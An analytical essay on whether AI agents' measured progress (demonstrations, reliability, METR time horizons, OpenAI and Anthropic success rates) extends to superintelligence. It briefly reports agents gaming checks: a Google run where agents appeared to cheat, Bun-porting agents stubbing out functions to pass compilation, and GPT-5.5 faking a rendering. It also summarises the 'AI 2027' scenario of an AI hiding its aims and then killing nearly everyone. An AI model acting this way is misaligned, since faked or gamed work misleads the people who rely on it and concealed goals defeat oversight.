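Scott Alexander's open letter replying to Pinker is mainly empirical. He writes that the models that are best at translation or forecasting are also the best at "fuzzy" skills, including agency and acting over long periods. If agency grows along with everything else, developers will not get an extremely intelligent system that just sits there. The length of the tasks that agents now complete supports his argument. But Everitt and colleagues found little connection between how capable a model was and how fully it used its abilities, though the models they tested are now old.

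Alexander's observation is about how well models pursue goals. The doom scenario in "AI 2027", which he co-wrote, also requires an AI to keep one aim steady through thousands of different tasks. In it, the AI hides its aims for years, until people believe they have made it safe, and then kills nearly everyone. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The 2026 experiments on preferences found no aim that steady, but they tested much weaker models than the one in the story and examined stated choices, not hidden aims.

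A superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, could take all its final goals from people, so the extrapolation to superintelligence requires less than the doom scenario does. The system would still have to choose intermediate goals extremely well, since someone who asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease cannot also make the thousands of decisions about what to try next. Whether current methods can teach that skill is a serious question for the scaling argument, because those decisions are judgement tasks.

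People have no agreed way to tell who is best at deciding what is ultimately worth doing, so nobody could say what it would mean for a machine to be far better at it. This weakens an objection critics might raise, that such decisions are a cognitive task too and a system that leaves them to people is therefore not superintelligent.

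## Can agents do at work what they do in demonstrations?

A demonstration shows only that an agent succeeded at least once, but an employer needs to know how often it succeeds. Failed attempts hardly matter for the proofs of 2026, since one correct proof establishes a theorem, but a payroll has to be right every month. If agents do remarkable things in demonstrations but fail too often in ordinary jobs, and more scale does not help, then reliability is the kind of missing capacity that the gap objection depends on.

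### How a demonstration can mislead

Suppose an agent builds a working online shop in 30% of its attempts. Its developer tries five times and publishes a video of a success. The chance of getting at least one success is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

so the developer will usually have a video to publish. Every frame may be genuine, but a viewer who does not know about the other attempts will think the agent much better than it is.

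| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 1 try | In 5 tries | In 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | practically certain |

After 20 tries, a developer is about as sure to have a good video of an agent that succeeds 30% of the time as of one that succeeds 90% of the time, although a customer would notice a large difference.

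People may also have helped in ways the video leaves out, such as writing very detailed instructions, restarting an agent that got stuck, or pointing out a mistake halfway through. Such help is common. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

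Developers also tend to demonstrate tasks that are easy to check. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys and asking for a game console. The model figured out how to control the keys and wrote six games that worked the first time. He also told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to cities, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues. Both projects look like successes on the day of the demonstration, but anyone can check the games in a minute, while it takes a year to find out whether the business earns $20,000.

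A single run is weak evidence of how reliable an agent is, even if the developer reports it honestly. An agent that fails four times in five still has a 20% chance of succeeding on its first public attempt. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, a tester needs to see 29 successes in a row. For a success rate of at least 99%, the tester needs 299, and for 99.9%, about 3,000.

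### Why the last few percent take so long

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, described the same problem from the developer's side in an October 2025 interview with Patel. He measures reliability in nines, so an agent that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. He said each additional nine takes as much work as the one before, and that Tesla gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there and still needed more.

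Suppose an office gives an agent 20 tasks a day. At a 90% success rate it makes two mistakes a day, at 99% one a week, and at 99.9% one every ten weeks. Many offices would need someone to check all of the 90% agent's work but could let the 99.9% agent work unchecked. By Karpathy's rule, a developer whose demonstration works nine times in ten has done only a third of the work needed to build the 99.9% agent.

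The rule comes from driving, where a mistake can kill someone and can't be undone. In an office, a second check can sometimes add a nine of reliability with less work. If an agent gets 90% of tasks right and a reviewer catches 90% of its mistakes, the two together get 99% right. This works less well when the reviewer is another copy of the same model, because it may overlook the same mistakes.

Karpathy's rule is also compatible with the scaling argument. It predicts a long delay between an impressive demonstration and a dependable product, but it doesn't limit how reliable the product can become, and companies that keep increasing their efforts could add nines of reliability faster and faster. The gap objection depends on the stronger claim that at some point further work stops adding nines.

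### An operating system for $916

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built a working operating system from scratch. Google was promoting a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and an app for running agents. mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) reports that 93 agents made 15,314 calls to the model in 12 hours, at a cost of $916.92.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined Google's announcement in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* Google had said the agents worked from a single prompt, but disclosed halfway through its account that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Outsiders can't tell how many versions the team tried or how much of the design the prompt already contained. If people had worked out most of the design in advance, the agents' part was much smaller than the headline implied.

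Google also said that the final run needed no guidance or corrections from a human, but it did not define what would count as guidance or correction. Its software could kill and restart agents that got stuck. In an earlier run the agents appeared to cheat, so the team added safeguards and started again. Google did not say how many runs it took to get one that worked. The $916.92 appears to be the price of the successful run alone. If one run in five succeeds, a working system costs about $4,600 on average, plus the wages of the people who check which run worked.

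The agents' task may also have been easier than it sounds. Simple operating systems are a common student project, and many are online. Google raised the possibility that the agents had reproduced existing code, but it reported no comparison with public projects. It has not released the prompt, the code or the records of the run, so nobody else can make the comparison.

Rabanser and colleagues credited Google with publishing the cost, which many companies leave out. They also thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for a very long time without getting stuck or confused. One reader objected that this does not follow, since Rabanser's group had just shown how little anyone knows about the run. The reader seems right about this case, especially as Google had built software to restart stuck agents, but the general claim has better support elsewhere.

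Narayanan and Kapoor would still rather improve such experiments than dismiss them. They use the term "open-world evaluations" for tests on one long, realistic task, usually in a single run that the experimenter describes. Ordinary benchmarks can't cover such tasks, partly because of the cost. At Google's price, 299 runs to establish 99% reliability would cost about $274,000. In April 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and many co-authors introduced CRUX, a project for running open-world evaluations. By August, Narayanan and Kapoor had concluded from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, as was Google's one run, but researchers with no product to sell have less reason to publish only the successes.

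Companies have continued to announce similar results. In November, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and installer. The questions about Google's project apply here too, particularly how detailed the instructions were and how many attempts came before.

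### Porting Bun in eleven days

A project at Anthropic from 3 to 14 May 2026, just before Google's announcement, is much better documented because the engineer who ran it published what went wrong.

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. Bun's creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this with an early version of Claude Fable 5. The program had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files.

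Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on the rest. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. None of the code worked at first. The agents divided about 16,000 compiler errors among themselves, then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

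The agents needed a lot of supervision, and Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the main run, they began undoing one another's work with careless commands. When he asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He fixed such problems by changing the instructions, for example by telling reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

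The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year, so the computing would cost $55,000 for each year of an engineer's work it replaced. Willison (2026), a programmer outside the company, inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found strong evidence that it runs on the new version.

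This is much better evidence that agents can do large jobs than Google's demonstration was, but the job was unusually suitable for them. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and people had already made the design decisions when they wrote the Zig version. The old program's tests, which make more than a million checks, could also be used on the new one because they did not depend on the programming language.

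Even so, the tests missed 19 known errors, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case an agent left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Every test passed, but real projects then exceeded the limit. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, so users probably gained overall.

### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

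Company records can show how often agents succeed at work people actually wanted done. In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave success rates for agents working alone. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

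The announcement and the figures can both be true, because an agent may be able to do a task that takes several days when someone directs it and still fail at most one-day tasks when it works alone. Anyone who heard only the September announcement would probably have overestimated the October success rate.

The agents were much better at some kinds of work than at others. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The communication, analysis and infrastructure rows are broad categories, and the others are specific kinds of task.

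| Work at OpenAI | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. OpenAI explained in September that a model judges whether each task succeeded and that the figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so mistakes that nobody noticed could make the rates too high. OpenAI also warns that researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents.

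The success rate can rise without the agents improving if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run models. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks, the overall rate is 30%. If it grows to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 47%.

The change could also have worked against the agents, if researchers gave them harder tasks as they came to trust them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who asked Codex, OpenAI's agent, for something that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's figures compare tasks of similar length, which allows for part of this shift. But tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so these data can't show how much of the rise is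 due to better models.

Even if the improvement is real and continues, dependable agents are still some way off. The odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by a factor of about 2.9 in seven months. At that pace, the success rate would reach 90% in early 2028 and 99% in mid-2029, and each further tenfold cut in the failure rate would take about 15 months. These estimates are rough because they rest on two measurements and a changing set of tasks.

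### Why unreliable agents can still be worth using

OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail more than half the time. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. When OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, according to Infobae (2026). The survey questions were hypothetical, but there are other signs that people rely on the agents. Some OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers with technical problems, but attendance has fallen during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

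The value of an agent depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46% of tasks that would take a person three hours. On average it saves about 83 minutes per task, before subtracting the time spent briefing it and checking its answer. If that takes ten minutes, the person gains 73 minutes. If it takes 90 minutes, the person loses seven. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, so checking takes longer than it seems.

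The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings, and Infobae adds that none of the measured work ran without people. The figures therefore show that delegation grew quickly, but they don't measure how often Claude succeeds.

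### Who had the ideas?

Deciding what to try is a judgement task. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining credited people with all the main ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

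These are a few people's recollections, and people may overestimate their own contributions. The change between two models released two months apart is still interesting because it came in the area where critics expect least from current methods. The researchers complained that agents have poor research judgement and produce "AI slop", but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Between January and August, high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote at OpenAI, so researchers were hardly asking agents to do it.

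### Work that clients and employers judge

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and an agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported the first results in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

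The best score rose about sixfold in less than a year, but agents still failed more than four projects in five. Human judges were important for catching faked work. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5 submitted a faked rendering, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

Office work is hard for a different reason: the information a worker needs is often scattered. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks. The models have to work from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5 did best but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the requirements.

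The 3% figure makes the model look worse than it is. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 on only 3% of tasks. A report that meets 17 of the 20 could be a useful draft, but it could also be worthless if one of the three it misses is the requirement to use the right year's sales figures.

Epoch AI tested six newer models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 17 points more, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did match the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

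The 17-point difference is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from benchmark scores alone. If two models with the same score differ this much at work, the score doesn't measure something that employers care about. But Epoch AI is a small research organisation that chose its own tasks and set its own standard, so another employer might rank the models differently.

### More code than software

Even successful agents may change the final result less than expected. In August, OpenAI's research division ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Fortune's Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for every human day, but the figure measures running time, including time when an agent is stuck.

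The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared activity with results outside the AI companies. They found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described the study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

This is about what one would expect if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work on a release, and the rest is planning, testing and talking to users. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the total time falls to

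0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, so the team can make about 1.3 times as many releases. Making coding infinitely fast would still raise releases by only 56%. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and the real share may differ. The extra code may also simply be worth less. In either case, a large increase in what agents write is weak evidence of a large increase in what people get from it.

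OpenAI makes the same point about its own research, saying that the tasks agents are worst at will take up more and more of its researchers' time. This is a reason to expect slower effects from scaling, but it is a permanent limit only if agents never learn to do the remaining tasks.

### Do agents lack ability, context or tools?

An agent may fail at a job because it lacks the ability, the information an employee would have, or suitable software. Providing the information or software would not require a new kind of AI, so failures from those causes give little support to the gap objection.

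Software clearly explains some failures. Sumner changed a few lines of instructions, and the Bun agents stopped undoing one another's work. The later results on the Remote Labor Index also came from a better setup, which gave the agents up to 24 hours of computing per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. The setup therefore probably accounts for some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but the published scores do not separate its effect from that of better models.

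Missing context is harder to assess. An excellent engineer would also do badly on the first day at a new company, knowing nothing about its customers or past decisions. The need for context may help explain why agents at OpenAI do well when the information is in front of them, as when they monitor a training run. But the models tested on AA-Briefcase had the files and still missed most of what some tasks required. Finding the one email that matters among thousands is itself a skill that good employees have.

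Epoch AI's results point most clearly to missing ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. More documents or better software would not obviously help a model that can compare two reports and still picks the worse one. Defenders of the scaling argument can reply that developers only recently began training models on such work, and that success rates on other tasks have risen quickly. This may be true, but the evidence on judgement comes from interviews and hand grading at a single date, so it shows a shortfall but not how fast it is shrinking.

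## Can the measured trends be extended to superintelligence?

People who expect superintelligence soon often cite the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. The horizon has grown from seconds to many hours, and if the trend continues, it will reach tasks that take a person a year. Extending the trend makes sense only if the horizon tracks the abilities that matter and whatever drives its growth will keep doing so.

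### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers assemble tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They pay skilled professionals to attempt most of them and average the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve relating success to the human time. The curve has a simple form in terms of odds (a success rate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1):

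odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Cutting the task to a quarter of its length raised the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, so b was about 1, and this value and the 50% horizon determine the rest of the model's curve.

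| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 99% |

The last row is only an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can run on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with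 the mixed group.

### How fast the horizon is growing

METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 it repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

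The individual estimates are much less certain than the direction of the trend. When METR changed its tasks in early 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR also began to run out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the model solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. In the version with 228 tasks, 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest.

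Longer tasks can repair the measurement, but models did badly on the judgement tasks that the November update also included. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and said the result did not surprise him. This is a single measurement, with a score of zero on test design, so it can't show how fast models are improving at such work or provide a doubling time.

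### What Witkin and Marcus object to

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are unrealistic. They involve no other agents, few of them penalize a single mistake, and little changes except through the agent's actions. METR gave its tasks "messiness" scores for such features, and no model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

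Witkin also criticizes the data. Around a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied 97 of METR's original 170 tasks, have public solutions that models may have seen in training. METR based the human time for each task on about three people. It found most of them through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks rewarded them for working slowly.

The point about pay is weak, because METR also paid for speed. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $80 an hour would earn an extra $80 by taking an hour longer, but a $320 bonus for being the fastest. The small and unusual sample is a stronger objection to the length of the horizons than to their growth. If the people in it were twice as slow as typical engineers on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged.

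In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter by rerunning the analysis with uncertain human times and with the failed human attempts that METR had left out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

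Training on public solutions could also distort the growth rate if newer models have seen more of them. *WeirdML time horizons*, an independent series based on unusual machine-learning problems, reports much longer horizons than METR's, but its horizons also double quickly, about every five months. Training on public solutions is therefore unlikely to explain most of the growth.

Witkin's objection about realism holds up best, and METR largely agrees with it. METR warns that its figures describe a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge, and that most jobs are not made up of well-specified tasks. It also warns that success rates fall substantially when people judge an agent's work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests. "Almost nothing" goes too far, but an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do a day of somebody's job.

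In May 2026, after the result for Mythos Preview alarmed many people online, Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that much of the recent gain probably came from symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from bigger models. The point about tools counts against the narrow claim that scaling pretraining is enough, but not against the broad one. The point about reliability is more serious. If b stays at 1 and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about seven months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about two years after. Requiring higher reliability would therefore delay the trend but not stop it, provided that b doesn't fall.

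Marcus also says that people who extend the line commit the "trillion pound baby fallacy". Babies double their weight in a few months, and an eight-pound baby that kept doubling every four months would weigh a trillion pounds at about the age of twelve. He is right that the doubling must end, but nobody can tell from the data where. Growth that levels off usually follows an S-shaped curve, on which the growth rate at horizon x is its full rate multiplied by (1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. At a horizon of 16 hours, growth would still be at 99% of its full rate if the ceiling were 2,000 hours and at 84% if it were 100 hours. With measurements as noisy as METR's, neither slowdown would be visible. METR declines to fit such curves because small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings.

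The baby is also a special case, because biologists know roughly how big people get, but nobody has a comparable figure for software agents. The trend line could even bend upwards, because going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills, while an engineer who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project without learning much.

### What has been pushing the line up

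Some of the recent speed may come from changes that can happen only once. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Suppose a company devotes 1% of its computing power to reinforcement learning and its total computing power triples every year. Raising that share to 50% within a year would multiply the computing power for reinforcement learning by 150. After that, it could grow little faster than the total. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no dramatic slowdown yet, though METR's change of tasks makes it hard to compare with the 89 days measured earlier.

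The Epoch Capabilities Index is a second way to measure the trend. Naam, a writer who has criticised METR's graph, cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at the recent pace of about 14 points a year, and every ten months at the earlier pace of 6 points a year. The rule has become more important because METR considers its measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index to estimate that the best public models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

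That estimate is two steps removed from any observation of a model completing such a task. Like the index, it also relies on questions with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted, and that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML, where the models had no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

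Mythos Preview was a large jump on the index, but Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the faster pace may be temporary. Leaked information describes the model as the first of a larger class, so Anthropic may have used more computing power than its usual trend implies. If so, later models would return to a slower pace. The post adds that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to the benchmarks it reports itself.

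### Sixteen minutes

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared these extrapolations with records of how agents perform inside AI companies. According to his November 2026 analysis, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The index implies horizons 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

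Part of that gap arises because METR's times come from people new to the task, while a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. If this accounts for a factor of ten, a factor of about three remains for OpenAI, which messier work could easily explain. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

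OpenAI publishes success rates for two task lengths. Fitting METR's curve to them gives a 50% and an 80% time horizon for each month, which allows a rough check.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied b | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

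The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones, so the delay between a model's 50% and 80% horizons grew. The 80% figures are uncertain because the calculation extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. Their match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck.

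The curve may also be flatter because some of the tasks that researchers give agents are impossible or too vague. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so these tasks will hold down the 80% horizon however good the agents become. Naam tries to correct for this, but any correction involves guesswork. Some of the failures on vague tasks should also still count against the agents, because a good employee would ask what the request meant.

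### The growth rate matters more than the gap

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Naam's figures imply a benchmark horizon of 33 × 16 minutes, or 8.8 hours, at 80% success. The time it would take to reach a 2,000-hour task is

time = doubling time × log₂(2,000 hours / present horizon)

From 8.8 hours, that takes 7.8 doublings. From 16 minutes, it takes 12.9.

| Doubling time | From the benchmark level (8.8 hours) | From the field level (16 minutes) |
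|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 28 months | 46 months |
| 6 months | about 4 years | about 6½ years |
| 12 months | about 8 years | about 13 years |

If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the 33-fold gap delays year-long tasks by only a year and a half. If the field figure doubles once a year, the delay is about ten years. Critics who point out how little agents can reliably do today therefore have a weaker case than it seems, unless they can also show that the field figure is growing slowly. Naam's evidence on growth covers only a few months, which is too short a period to settle whether it is.

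Reaching 2,000 hours would not amount to superintelligence either. An AI at that level would usually succeed at software projects that take a newcomer a year, which is an extraordinary ability but one that people already have. The scale also measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, so it cannot include tasks that nobody has completed, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026. Extrapolating from year-long projects to a system that far exceeds the best humans therefore requires a further argument.

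### Which ability does the line describe?

Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated. This applies only partly to METR's graph, because the graph measures hours of work in one field. One can accept that a model that completes four-hour software tasks is ahead of one that completes four-minute tasks without having a theory of intelligence.

The objection applies again when someone extends the software trend to all other kinds of work. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Alexander replied that a steadily improving system will eventually surpass people even at its weak points, and time horizons can be used to estimate how far those weak points lag. If a model's horizon for some kind of work is a thousandth of its horizon for software, the gap is about ten doublings. If both horizons double every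 3.6 months, the weaker ability will reach any given level about three years after the software ability does.

METR's follow-up work partly supports Alexander, because it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. But his reply depends on the weaker abilities growing at a similar rate, and benchmarks can't establish that for abilities they don't measure. Even if intelligence has a common factor, Pinker could make his case by finding one ability that superintelligence requires and that is growing slowly or not at all. Research judgement is the obvious candidate.

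### AI that speeds up AI research

The best answer to that problem for people who expect superintelligence soon is that AI may speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. Their argument runs from delegating tasks to an "intelligence explosion":

1. Agents complete tasks that AI researchers give them.
2. The researchers therefore get more research done.
3. Their company produces better models sooner.
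4. Each better model speeds up the research by more than the last one did.
5. The loop continues until AI surpasses people at virtually everything.

Records from companies and outside testers support step 1 for many kinds of work. Step 2 is harder to establish, because agents can write far more code without producing proportionally more finished software. Until November 2026, outsiders had little evidence on step 3.

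METR then published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, with access to staff, data on training and computing power, and results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the main calculation, based on the company's own benchmark index, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

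METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The acceleration began around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR gave little weight to polls on Anthropic's Slack, in which staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because staff answered quickly and a speedup for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

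Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% in particular. The redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

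### How solid is the doubling?

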